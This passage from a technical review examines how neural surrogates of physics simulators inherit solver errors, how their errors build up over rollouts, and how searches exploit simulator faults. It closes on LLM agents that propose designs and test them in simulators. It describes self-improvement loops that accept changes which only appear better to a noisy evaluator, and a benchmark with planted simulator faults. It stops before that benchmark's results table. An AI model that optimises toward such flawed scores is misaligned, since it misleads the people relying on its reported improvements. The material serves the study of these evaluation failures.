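The advantage disappears if the surrogate has the same form as the simulator. When Koehler and Thuerey train the surrogate on an explicit scheme that also uses two cells, it recovers that scheme exactly and the ratio is 1. Broader training data also reduce the advantage and eventually reverse it. On a test wave that fits five times into the domain, the ratio was 0.57 after training on the longest wave alone, 0.72 on the four longest, 1.00 on the seven longest and 2.30 on the twenty longest. With more waves in the data, the fit also has to account for the scheme's errors on short waves, and two fitted numbers can't match them all.

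Whether the surrogate is more accurate than the simulator at wavelengths shorter or longer than the training one depends on where the simulator is weakest. For the diffusion equation, which describes how heat spreads, the surrogate is again more accurate at shorter wavelengths. For Poisson's equation, which gives the voltage around fixed charges, Koehler and Thuerey trained the surrogate on an iterative solver that they stopped early. Such a solver corrects short-wave errors quickly and long-wave errors slowly, so the surrogate is more accurate at longer wavelengths.

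### Tests with neural networks

Koehler and Thuerey then replaced the two-number formula with small neural networks of about 30,000 parameters each. A convolutional network calculates each new value from nearby cells, and a dilated residual network does the same from a wider range of cells. A Fourier neural operator works on the wave components of the whole pattern, and a transformer lets every cell influence every other. They trained each network on single steps of the implicit scheme on 100 cells, at a Courant number of 3, using examples that contained only the longest wave.

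The first test used the same kind of starting states as training. None of the networks beat the scheme at the first step, since they were trained to copy exactly that step. Over further steps, nearly all became more accurate than the scheme because their errors built up more slowly. They also beat the more accurate explicit scheme, which the two-number formula could only copy.

In the second test, the starting states mixed the five longest waves. Only the convolutional network did as well as the simple formula had. Koehler and Thuerey suggest that it can't learn the scheme's error pattern across the whole domain because it uses only nearby cells. In a follow-up, they varied how many cells the network could use. The best version covered four cells, just enough for a pattern that moves three cells per step. Its ratio after ten steps was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for eleven cells. Fourier neural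 operators also did better with fewer wave components, with a ratio of 0.59 for two and 0.88 for twelve. The Fourier results fit poorly with the main result, because the paper describes the follow-up as the same test, in which networks with a global view were supposed to have little success.

Burgers' equation is harder because each part of the pattern moves at a speed that depends on its height. Fast parts catch up with slow ones and form a steep front, called a shock. An implicit solver needs the new speeds to calculate the new speeds, so it starts with a guess and refines it over repeated passes. The training simulator made only one pass, using the speeds from the previous step as its guess, and its shocks travelled at the wrong speed. The reference simulator repeated the passes until the solution converged.

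The main network in this experiment was a UNet, a convolutional network that works at several grid resolutions. It learned from only the first step of each run, when the wave was still smooth. When Koehler and Thuerey ran it forward, it moved the shocks more accurately than the simulator that trained it. The ratio of its error to the simulator's fell to about 0.85 at the third step and returned to 1 at the seventh. A dilated residual network did better, with a ratio of 0.65 after ten steps, but a transformer was never more accurate than the simulator, and its ratio reached 1.68.

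They repeated the UNet experiment with better training simulators:

| Passes per step in the training simulator | Lowest ratio over eight steps | Ratio after eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 3 | never below 1 | 1.47 |
| 4 | never below 1 | 1.84 |

A second pass removes almost all of the surrogate's advantage. As the simulator improves, its error falls below the surrogate's emulation error. In this example, running the simulator properly would have been easier than relying on a network to correct it. Koehler and Thuerey reply that running large simulations to full convergence often takes too much computation, so real training data contain errors of this kind.

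All of these problems are one-dimensional, with at most 100 cells, and the training simulators are deliberately poor. The paper does not claim that the effect is universal and says that it depends on the equation, the solver, the network and the number of steps. This evidence is not a reason to expect a surrogate for airliner drag to be more accurate than the RANS code that trained it.

### Would it also work for wrong physics?

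The errors in these experiments are all numerical. The simulator and the better solver approximate the same equation, so a ratio below 1 means the surrogate is closer than the simulator to the exact solution of that equation. The surrogate may still be far from the real system if the equation is wrong.

The surrogate was more accurate than the implicit scheme because the scheme's error involved many cells and the surrogate's formula could use only two. A surrogate's form rarely keeps it from reproducing errors caused by missing physics. If real waves lose 2% of their height to friction at every step and the simulator leaves friction out, its waves are frictionless at every wavelength, and so is the simplest formula that fits them.

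The two-number surrogate shrinks a flat pattern by 2.3% per step. That figure depends only on the scheme, the Courant number and the training wavelength. It would be the same if the real friction were zero or ten times larger, so it is not evidence that the surrogate has discovered friction.

An architecture could help if it enforced a law that the simulator breaks, such as conservation of mass. But its designer would need to know the law in advance, and the doubtful part of a simulator is usually subtler. Turbulence models, for example, normally conserve mass and momentum but may misplace the point where the flow separates.

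Even adding some runs with better physics may not help much. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* trains networks on a mixture of low- and high-fidelity simulations that differ only in numerical error. It leaves out modelling error because there is limited evidence that networks can transfer what they learn between levels of physical modelling.

### When networks learn the simulator's errors

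*What You See is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024) reports that neural networks absorb numerical errors. It studies hybrid models, in which a network replaces one unknown term of a known equation. Many researchers trust hybrids more than pure networks because most of the equation is fixed. In one test, the hybrid calculates how a Burgers wave carries itself along, and the network must learn from simulated data the viscosity term, which smooths the wave.

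A numerical scheme replaces each slope with a difference between neighbouring cells. The part of the slope that this misses is called truncation error. The training data contain the truncation error of the simulator's scheme, which we can call $\tau_{\text{data}}$, and the hybrid's own scheme adds another, $\tau_{\text{hybrid}}$. Since the network is the only adjustable part, training makes it learn

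$$f_{\text{network}} \approx \nu \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + \left(\tau_{\text{data}} - \tau_{\text{hybrid}}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity. The first term is physics, and the bracket is an artefact of the two schemes.

The artefact can be large. The main truncation error of a simple upwind scheme acts like extra viscosity, equal to half the flow speed times the cell width. With a speed of 1 and cells 0.01 wide, the extra viscosity is 0.005. If the true viscosity is 0.01 and the hybrid's own scheme is very accurate, the network learns a viscosity of about 0.015. The hybrid would reproduce the training data well, but anyone who interpreted the learned term as physical would overestimate the viscosity by about 50%.

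If the hybrid uses the same scheme as the simulator, the truncation errors largely cancel. Mohan and colleagues conclude that hybrids that seem to extrapolate well probably do so only when the schemes match, which is rare in practical applications. They also suggest that a large training set built from many solvers could confuse a network, because each solver leaves its own artefacts in otherwise similar data. Their tests use two one-dimensional equations, so their evidence is as narrow as Koehler and Thuerey's.

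The two studies are compatible. In both, the networks learned to match their training data, including its errors, but they behaved differently outside that data. A hybrid's network has to compensate for any mismatch between two schemes, so training pushes it to learn the artefact. Koehler and Thuerey's best surrogates were too restricted to learn all of the artefact, and the surrogates' advantage shrank as their capacity increased.

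*Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* provides evidence of copying on a more realistic problem. Its simulations calculate the stress in a stretched, rubber-like plate with holes, using different numbers of solver iterations. The network also receives a number indicating each run's accuracy. When users ask the trained network for a given accuracy, its error closely follows the simulator's error at that setting, so it has learned to reproduce unfinished calculations. At the finest setting, the network's error levels off above the simulator's.

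### How a more accurate surrogate gets a worse score

The wave table shows how a benchmark can rank a less accurate model first. At a wavelength of 10 cells, the surrogate's error in height is about 7 percentage points and the simulator's is about 12. If the benchmark uses the simulator as its reference, the surrogate's measured error is about 5 points. A rival that copies the simulator perfectly has a measured error of zero and ranks first, although its actual error is about 12 points. Koehler and Thuerey call this a paradox. It is related to the reversals in weather forecasting, where models scored best against the analysis they had learned from.

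A poor score against the training simulator is not evidence that a surrogate is more accurate than the simulator. The surrogate is usually wrong, and distinguishing the two cases requires a more accurate reference.

Köhler's (2026) dissertation, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, builds on this work and separates the roles a solver can play in such a study. A solver can supply the training data, serve as the reference, run inside the training loop, be the baseline for claims about speed and accuracy, or be the classical method that a network's design resembles. In the usual test, one solver supplies the data, the reference and the baseline. Users of a fixed dataset such as PDEBench, which also supplied some of the references in CAE-Bench, can't change the solver that made the data. Köhler argues that they therefore can't tell whether a surrogate merely reproduces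 that solver's errors. The dissertation recommends that benchmarks use high-fidelity references and distribute the program that generates the data, so that users can produce more accurate runs.

Koehler and Thuerey also co-wrote *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training*, but that paper scores every surrogate against the finest version of its training solver. It gives three reasons. It aims to find which mixture of low- and high-fidelity runs trains the best surrogate, so it treats the small error left in the finest runs as part of the reference. That error is the same for every mixture, so removing it should not change their ranking. And some of the problems on irregular meshes need too much computation to converge fully.

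The second reason isn't guaranteed to hold. If one mixture's errors follow the reference's error more closely than another's, the ranking of the mixtures can change, as the formula for mean squared error in the previous section shows. The paper therefore includes a check on the two-dimensional Poisson problem, for which a converged solution is available. The surrogates' errors against that solution were at most about 0.5% larger in relative terms than against the reference, for example 20.64% instead of 20.56%. The advantage of mixed training over training on the finest runs alone changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

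The check worked because the reference was accurate enough. The finest runs had a target error of about 0.5%, while the best surrogates had errors of about 1.8%. The paper doesn't report the same check for its airfoils or its rubber-like plates. In Koehler and Thuerey's experiments, by contrast, the simulator's error was large compared with the emulation error. To find out which situation they are in, benchmark designers can rerun a few test cases with a finer grid and tighter tolerances, then compare the change in the results with the gaps between the models' scores.

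## How do errors grow when a model is run step after step?

Simulators of weather, flowing air or exploding stars calculate a system's state a moment later, then repeat the calculation from the result. Surrogates for such simulators usually work the same way, and engineers call the repeated run a rollout. A test score typically covers one step from a state that the simulator supplied, but in a rollout the surrogate starts each new step from its own output, including any errors. Koehler and Thuerey's best networks became more accurate than their solver in rollouts because the networks' errors built up more slowly. More often, a surrogate's errors build up until the rollout drifts away from the simulator or crashes.

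### A bound on the error

Let $\Phi$ be the simulator's step and $f$ the surrogate's. After $t$ steps the simulator has reached the state $y_t$ and the surrogate has reached $x_t$. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) splits the error after the next step into two parts:

$$x_{t+1} - y_{t+1} = \left[f(x_t) - \Phi(x_t)\right] + \left[\Phi(x_t) - \Phi(y_t)\right].$$

The first bracket is the new error the surrogate makes in this step. The second is the old error after the simulator's equations have acted on it.

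Suppose the new error is never larger than $e$, and one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. The size of the error, $E_t$, then satisfies $E_{t+1} \le e + L E_t$. If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. Adding up the series gives

$$E_t \le e\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $et$ when $L = 1$. The table shows the bound as a multiple of $e$.

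| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,160 | 138,000 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off. When $L$ is above 1, a more accurate surrogate helps surprisingly little. At $L = 1.1$, halving $e$ gives about seven more steps before the error reaches a given size.

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow, so $L$ must be above 1. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) gives the lower bound as $\exp(\lambda \Delta t)$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\lambda$ is the rate at which nearby states separate. If differences double every ten steps, $L$ is at least 1.07. A faithful surrogate must therefore amplify errors, just as the simulator amplifies small changes in its starting state. For this reason, climate researchers evaluate long runs by comparing averages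 and variability instead of the weather on a particular day.

In the derivation, $e$ is the surrogate's error at the states that the surrogate itself reaches. A test set contains only the simulator's states, so $e$ can become much larger than the test error if a rollout drifts into unfamiliar conditions.

### Random errors and steady bias

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every new error points the same way. Suppose $L = 1$ and the errors are random and independent, with a typical size of $s$. They partly cancel, and the total typically grows as $s\sqrt{t}$. A constant bias $b$ never cancels, so it grows as $bt$. With both present, the typical error after $t$ steps is

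$$\sqrt{b^2t^2 + s^2t},$$

and the bias dominates once $t$ exceeds $(s/b)^2$.

If the bias is a tenth of the random error at each step, the accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated random error after 100 steps and is ten times larger after 10,000. Removing the bias would improve the one-step root-mean-square error by only about 0.5%, so a developer who looks only at the one-step score could easily miss the bias.

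Astronomers who compute orbits use this difference to check their programs. *Revisiting high-order Taylor methods for astrodynamics and celestial mechanics* (2021) explains that rounding errors should at best grow as the square root of time, a result called Brouwer's law, and that linear growth indicates a bias in the program.

Conventional simulators can also accumulate errors from step to step. *A wider state, not wider arithmetic, for single-precision time integration* (2026) examines programs that store numbers to about seven digits. When each step changes a stored value only in its last few digits, the rounding errors can keep the same sign for a long time. Halving the time step then doubles the accumulated rounding error, because the program rounds twice as often. If the rounding errors were random, halving the time step would increase the accumulated error by a factor of only about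 1.4.

### A network inside a collapsing star

In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) describe a surrogate that scored well in testing but led to a failed simulation. Their code simulates the core of a massive star as it collapses under gravity to the density of an atomic nucleus and then rebounds. At every step, a solver calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy in each grid cell. The solver takes more compute per call than any other physics routine in the code, so they trained a network on 2.74 million of its recorded calls to replace it.

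On held-out records, the network had an R² of 0.98 for the electron fraction, the number of electrons per proton or neutron. For the changes in energy, momentum and radiation, R² was between 0.87 and 0.94. When the network replaced the solver in the live code, the simulation crashed within two steps.

The main problem was the energy of the matter. In 59% of recorded steps it did not change, to the precision of the computer, and the network's error was about 5,500 times the size of a typical true change. The rest of the code calculates the density from the energy, and a 5% error in the energy made the density fall by a factor of about 100. Thümmler and Kuroda then had the network predict the electron fraction and the entropy instead, and calculated the energy from those with the solver's formula. The simulation lasted 102 steps.

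A slow drift remained. Early in the collapse, the electron fraction should stay almost constant at 0.443, but small errors in the same direction lowered it to 0.384, and the core contracted too fast. The simulation also entered states that the solver never produces. The entropy reached 62, while the highest value in the solver's records was 7.8. The network's training data did not cover these states.

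Thümmler and Kuroda measured the bias directly and found that, after the rebound, the average error was about a quarter of the average absolute error, with wide uncertainty. If the rest of the error were random and normally distributed, the accumulated bias would exceed the accumulated random error after about 25 steps. Another way of sampling the data gave larger biases, and on simulations of six other stars the ratio of average error to average absolute error was between 0.60 and 0.85.

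Thümmler and Kuroda also checked whether networks with lower test error last longer. They scored fourteen networks on the same held-out data and counted how many steps each survived. After they controlled for which cells the networks were trained on, the correlation between error and survival was −0.04. Without that control, the rank correlation was +0.73, because the two groups of networks differed in both error and survival. Networks trained only on the star's two innermost cells typically had an error of 0.150 in the electron fraction and lasted 75 steps, while those trained on cells from the whole star had an error of 0.023 and lasted 21 steps.

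Fourteen networks are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, other results suggest that the test score is a poor guide to how long a network will run. Two versions of one network, whose errors differed by 3%, lasted 56 and 397 steps. Another test ran identical networks in two implementations that agreed to about 15 digits per call, and one run passed 2,000 steps while the other crashed at step 293.

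### Sending uncertain cells back to the solver

Thümmler and Kuroda then added a common safeguard, which checks how far each cell's state is from the training data before each call and sends unfamiliar cells to the exact solver. The simulation then ran to the end of the test without crashing. But the rollout had left the training data almost everywhere, so the check sent 96.8% of cells to the solver. A better network hardly helped. In another comparison without the safeguard, one network ran four times as long as the other before crashing, but with the safeguard, the check still sent 98.1% of its cells to the solver, compared with 99.7% for the other.

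The check took 39% as long as a solver call and the network took 17%. Measured in solver calls, the average cost per cell was therefore

$$0.39 + 0.968 + 0.032 \times 0.17 \approx 1.36.$$

This part of the code took 36% longer than it would have without a network. By Thümmler and Kuroda's formula, the whole simulation took 4% to 6% longer. To break even, the check could have sent at most 53% of cells to the solver. A much faster check would raise that limit to 98%, but about that share of cells needed the solver. Even a perfect network that took no time to run would have made the code only about 1.2 times faster, because the solver accounted for only about 17% of the running time on the processor that took the longest.

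In a longer test of 6,000 steps, the check sent 99.88% of cells to the solver and the simulation never crashed. Yet the density at the star's centre ended up 19.9% lower than in a run that used only the solver. Spread over 6,000 steps, that is about 0.0033% per step. Independent random errors of that size would typically have added up to

$$0.0033\% \times \sqrt{6000} \approx 0.26\%,$$

or about 0.3%. They would have needed 36 million steps to reach 19.9%. In the actual run, the error stayed below 0.2% for about 600 steps and then grew in an almost straight line. Someone who checked only for crashes would have counted this run as a success.

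Thümmler and Kuroda attribute the straight line to a bias that accumulates, and random errors can't explain it. It is less certain that the network added a new error in the same direction at every step. In one monitored cell, the electron fraction and entropy shifted slightly within the first 25 steps and then stayed at that offset. A lasting offset could make the core contract at slightly the wrong speed, so the density error would keep growing without new errors from the network. The evidence comes from a single pair of runs in one code, before the rebound.

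### Learned parts of climate models

A climate model typically divides the atmosphere into cells around 100 kilometres wide, too large to show individual clouds. It uses simplified formulas to estimate the combined effect of the clouds in each cell. To replace these formulas, researchers have trained neural networks on finer simulations. They call a test on stored data "offline" and a test inside the running climate model "online".

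Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, trained 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine designs, and ran each one for a simulated year inside a simplified climate model. The table compares the standard design with three modified versions, including one without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Online errors cover only the runs that finished.

| Design | Offline heating error (°C per day) | Runs that finished the year | Online temperature error (°C) |
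|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 43% | 3.48 |
| Trained on absolute instead of squared error | 1.91 | 75% | 4.64 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28% | 2.51 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70% | 3.24 |

The second and third designs both had smaller offline errors than the standard one, but online, one was more stable and less accurate than the standard, while the other was less stable and more accurate. Training on three climates made no detectable difference offline but improved both online results. Within each design, offline error was still correlated with online error among the runs that finished. The rank correlation was between 0.31 and 0.86, depending on the design, which is a clearer link than in the star simulation.

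More recent networks are more stable. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, tested 90 networks based on winning entries in a public competition and on an earlier design. Most ran for four or five simulated years with little drift. Extra inputs improved the offline scores of every architecture, but Squeezeformer, the one with the best offline scores, then crashed within ten simulated days. ConvNeXt drifted badly without the extra inputs but had the smallest temperature errors with them.

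Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, replaced the formulas for cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow in the climate model ICON with neural networks. A network trained on 200,000 samples had an offline R² of 0.67, and ICON became unstable after 5 days. With 20 million samples, the same network design had an R² of 0.74 and ran for at least ten years. Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of stability, although in their results networks with a higher R² almost always ran for longer. Still, the scores could not have been used to predict that 0.67 would mean five days and 0.74 at least ten years. In the star simulation, which is a very different problem, a network with an R² of 0.98 lasted two steps.

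ICON ran stably with the network but was not more realistic. After parameter tuning, this version had a mismatch with observations of 0.61, compared with 0.35 for the version with conventional formulas. The whole gap came from July, and the two versions did equally well in January. The training data covered only 12 days of northern winter.

Surrogates that replace the entire atmosphere have a similar record. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write that many such weather models drift or become unstable after several months. Others, including SamudrACE, which combines a learned atmosphere with a learned ocean, run for centuries. A stable surrogate can still respond wrongly to new conditions. When researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in one such system, ACE2-SOM, the atmosphere settled into its new climate within about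 90 days. The ocean model connected to it warms much more slowly, so the system violated conservation of energy.

### What the remedies address

One remedy is to train a surrogate on several steps at a time, so that it learns from its own slightly wrong outputs. This mainly reduces the effective $L$. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) shows that if such training brings $L$ below 1, the error stays below a fixed limit however long the rollout. The paper assumes that training does this, and in a chaotic system it can't. *Small Models, Strong Priors* also reports that its surrogates became less accurate on single steps after this training.

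Thümmler and Kuroda had mixed results with this method. Before the star's rebound, training on eight steps made no measurable difference. After the rebound, a related method kept the radiation error flat over eight steps, while the ordinary network's error grew about fortyfold. The live simulation lasted 65 steps instead of 31, then failed in a part of the star that the training had not covered.

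Adding noise to a network's inputs during training makes it less sensitive to small random errors in the state it is given. *Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) used this method for a network that represents storm clouds in ICON, and the simulations stayed stable for at least 20 years. Thümmler and Kuroda argue that noise does little against a steady bias, which would explain why it can work well in one system and not in another.

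Heuer and colleagues also mixed in the conventional formulas wherever the network predicted that its own error would be large. A similar safeguard failed in the star simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda wanted to avoid running the solver, so every cell they sent back to it took time they were trying to save, whereas Heuer and colleagues wanted a more accurate climate and could adjust the mixture to fit observations.

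Building conservation laws into a surrogate prevents drift in totals such as mass. *Benchmarking Long Roll-outs of Auto-regressive Neural Operators* (Current, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) finds that correcting conserved quantities reduces the error of gas-flow surrogates over long rollouts. ACE2, an atmospheric surrogate that Beucler and colleagues describe, keeps the total mass of dry air constant and balances its water budget.

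A surrogate that conserves every total can still put quantities in the wrong place. When Sarauer and colleagues forced their network to conserve water in each cell, the clouds shifted to unrealistic positions, because in the original formulas rain and snow carry water down from one cell to the next. Two simpler rules were more useful. The first prevented negative amounts of water, and without it ICON crashed within days. The second kept outputs within the range seen in training. Together they typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at any step. In the star simulation, conservation rules and constant corrections could not remove about three quarters of the bias.

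Testing networks in the loop, meaning inside the running simulation, shows which one to use, though it doesn't improve them. ACE2's developers ran eight five-year simulations after each pass through the training data, and the version with the lowest one-step error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate. Testing one network per design is not enough, because networks that differ only in their random starting values can behave very differently. *Navigating the Noise* recommends at least a few dozen networks per design to detect large effects, and hundreds to detect small ones.

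The tests also need to cover every phase of the simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda used the solver to label the unfamiliar states that their network reached, then retrained the network on them. In the phase before the rebound, this extended the simulation from 102 steps to 557, but in the phase after it, the same method cut the average survival from 64 steps to 6.

### The solver's own error

Thümmler and Kuroda measured the 19.9% drift against their solver, not against a real star. Their code treats the star as one-dimensional, approximates the motion of the neutrinos and assumes one particular description of nuclear matter. The model-form error from these choices adds to the drift, as a simulator's error adds to emulation error in a single prediction. The drifting run's density would be about 12% too low if the solver's were 10% too high, and about 28% too low if the solver's were 10% too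 low.

The same applies to learned parts of climate models. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* compares its 90 networks only with the simulation that trained them, and notes that earlier studies had found biases specific to that simulator. Heuer and colleagues trained on a finer version of the same simulator but compared their results with observations. Several of their mixed versions represented rainfall better than ICON's conventional formulas. But the training simulation had too much rain at middle and high latitudes and in the tropical rain belt, so a network that copied it without drift would produce too much rain there too.

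## What happens when a search looks for the best result in a simulation?

Engineers often use a simulator or surrogate to compare thousands of designs and keep the best one. That design came out on top partly because it is good and partly because the simulator's error happened to favour it, so its score usually overstates how good it is, even if the simulator is right on average.

### Why the winner's score is too good

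Suppose 100 wings all have a true drag of 250 counts, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s = 4$ counts. Each wing's score is unbiased, but the lowest of the 100 scores is on average about $2.5s$ below the true drag. The wing the search selects therefore appears to have a drag of about 240 counts. With 1,000 wings the gap is about $3.2s$, and with a billion it is about $6s$.

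The bias remains when the wings really differ. The winner scores at least as well as the truly best wing, whose score is right on average. So the winner's average score is at least as good as the best wing's true drag, and the winner's true drag can't be better than that. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages. Decision analysts call the bias the optimizer's curse.

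*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. If the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of $t$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the winner on average keeps a fraction

$$h^2 = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

of its apparent lead over the average candidate. The table applies this to 100 wings, in drag counts.

| Spread of true drag ($t$) | Spread of errors ($s$) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
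|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 23.8 | 2.4 |

With the worst simulator, the search appears to improve the result most but actually improves it least. The search still helps in every row, and the disappointment is smaller when the candidates differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) also found this last pattern in their simulations, in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*.

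In a laboratory, testing the winner again would expose much of the bias in its score, because the second measurement has a new random error. A simulator normally gives the same answer to the same input, so running the winner again reproduces the error that helped it win.

An error that all the designs share cancels when they are compared, so it does not affect the choice. The trouble comes from errors that depend on the design. Let $x$ describe a wing's shape, and suppose the true drag is $250 + x^2$ and the simulator's error is $-4x$. For shapes between −2 and 2, the errors average zero. But the simulated drag is

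$$250 + x^2 - 4x = 246 + (x-2)^2,$$

so the search picks $x = 2$ and reports 246 counts. The true drag there is 254. The search has made the wing 4 counts worse than the one at $x = 0$ while reporting an improvement of 4.

Extreme scores also tend to come from the candidates with the largest errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected, because small schools have noisier averages. A surrogate's errors are usually largest far from its training data, so a search that can reach those regions will probably find its top-scoring candidates there.

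### Free energy

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about simulated evolution, in which a program varies designs at random, keeps those with the best scores and varies them again. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on swimming speed. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates each new position and speed from the previous ones and works well for ordinary motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them energy with no physical source and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

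A weight bouncing on a spring shows where such energy comes from. If the weight oscillates with angular frequency $\omega$ and the time step is $h$, each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy by $1 + \omega^2h^2$. When $\omega h$ is 0.02, the energy grows by about 4% in 100 steps, which is easy to miss. An oscillation five times as fast multiplies the energy by 2.7 in the same number of steps.

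Another fault, in the collision code, threw Sims's jumping creatures into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots ended up with only a few cells. Their feet then sank into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them back out hard enough to send the robots vibrating across the floor.

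Fixing one fault in a simulation sometimes only exposes another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

These are anecdotes, so they can't show how often searches exploit faults. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a controlled example. For each of four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, a program learned a simulator from experience in the original environment. The researchers then trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, entirely inside the learned simulator. With a standard learning method, the policies failed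 in the original environment in three of the four tasks.

### Computed winners in the laboratory

Drug researchers run some of the largest searches, using docking programs that fit each molecule in a library into a protein's pocket and score how well it should bind. According to Practical Fragments (2024), a drug-discovery blog, Brian Shoichet's group reported screens of more than 100 million molecules around 2019, and libraries of several billion are now becoming routine. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), from the same group and its collaborators, reports that as libraries grow, the top of the list can be dominated by rare molecules that score well because of flaws in the scoring function.

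If one molecule in ten million scores well only because of a fault in the scoring, a library of 7 million probably contains one at most, but a library of 2.6 billion contains about 260. Chemists may only be able to make and test a few hundred molecules.

Larger searches can still give better results. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against the same protein. The larger screen had a higher hit rate among its best-scoring molecules, and its hits bound more strongly. Only the larger screen produced molecules that measurably switched the receptor on or off. The comparison is weak because only 34 molecules from the smaller screen were tested experimentally, but the results suggest that the scores contained enough information to outweigh the artefacts.

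Materials databases also select for low calculated energy, counting a compound as stable if its energy is lower than that of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. The boundary between stable and unstable is the convex hull. The Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria databases each list around 100,000 compounds that DFT calculations predict to be stable. An error that makes a compound's calculated energy too low makes it more likely to be listed as stable.

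In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds on or near these hulls. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and identified the products with X-rays. Only eight formed a predicted structure or a slightly less stable variant. Three of the eight were already known, and three were new by the strictest standard.

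In ten other samples, atoms that should have occupied separate sites in the crystal shared them at random. X-ray measurements couldn't distinguish the ordered and disordered forms in three of these, so the predicted compound may have formed there too. The remaining samples gave other mixtures or phases that the researchers couldn't identify. The calculations assume perfect order at absolute zero, so much of the failure comes from physics they leave out, not just from chance errors in the calculated energies. Melting and rapid cooling can also lock disorder in, and another recipe might have worked for some compounds.

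Other tests have had very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe two, one by Gautier and colleagues and one by Narayan and colleagues. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) ranked database entries by how likely it was that a laboratory could make them. In the best-known test, a robotic laboratory called A-Lab was originally reported to have made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reduced the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform.

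| Test | Compounds tried | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, one chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues, sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, after correction | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | Disputed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier and colleagues searched a family of compounds that chemists understand well, and their predictions had wide margins. Their six purest products were at least 130 milli-electronvolts per atom below the hull, about five times the median margin of the eight compounds that formed in Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiments. An error in the calculation is less likely to produce a margin that large than a small one.

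### AI agents that do research inside simulators

Language models now propose designs for computer systems, test them in a simulator and revise them. Some programs that work this way, such as AlphaEvolve, keep the candidates that score best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* shows how such a loop can go wrong. Suppose every proposed change makes a system worse by an amount $e$, and the test has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $e$. About one change in six will still look like an improvement. If the loop accepts only those changes, they will appear to improve the system by about $0.5e$ on average, though each makes it worse by $e$.

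An agent that understood the simulator could disregard its predictions when its faults mattered. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this on problems about the servers that run language models, such as which machine should handle each request. The model being tested gets four candidate designs, a workload, and a simulator's code and predictions, and must choose the fastest design.

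Hwang and colleagues inserted one of seven faults into the simulator. One fault makes the simulator ignore the slowdown that occurs when data transfers share a network connection. Each fault appears in pairs of problems that have different workloads but the same designs and the same recommendation from the faulty simulator. The recommendation is right for one workload despite the fault, but for the other a different design does better in the original simulator. Always following the recommendation therefore scores 50%, and no other fixed rule scores higher.

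Hwang and colleagues gave 29 such pairs to 13 models, three times each. Without a simulator, the models scored 20% to 37%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the original simulator, they scored 90% to 100%. Their scores differed more clearly with the faulty simulator. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to review its choice and name any limitation that mattered, without giving it new evidence. The table shows six of the models.

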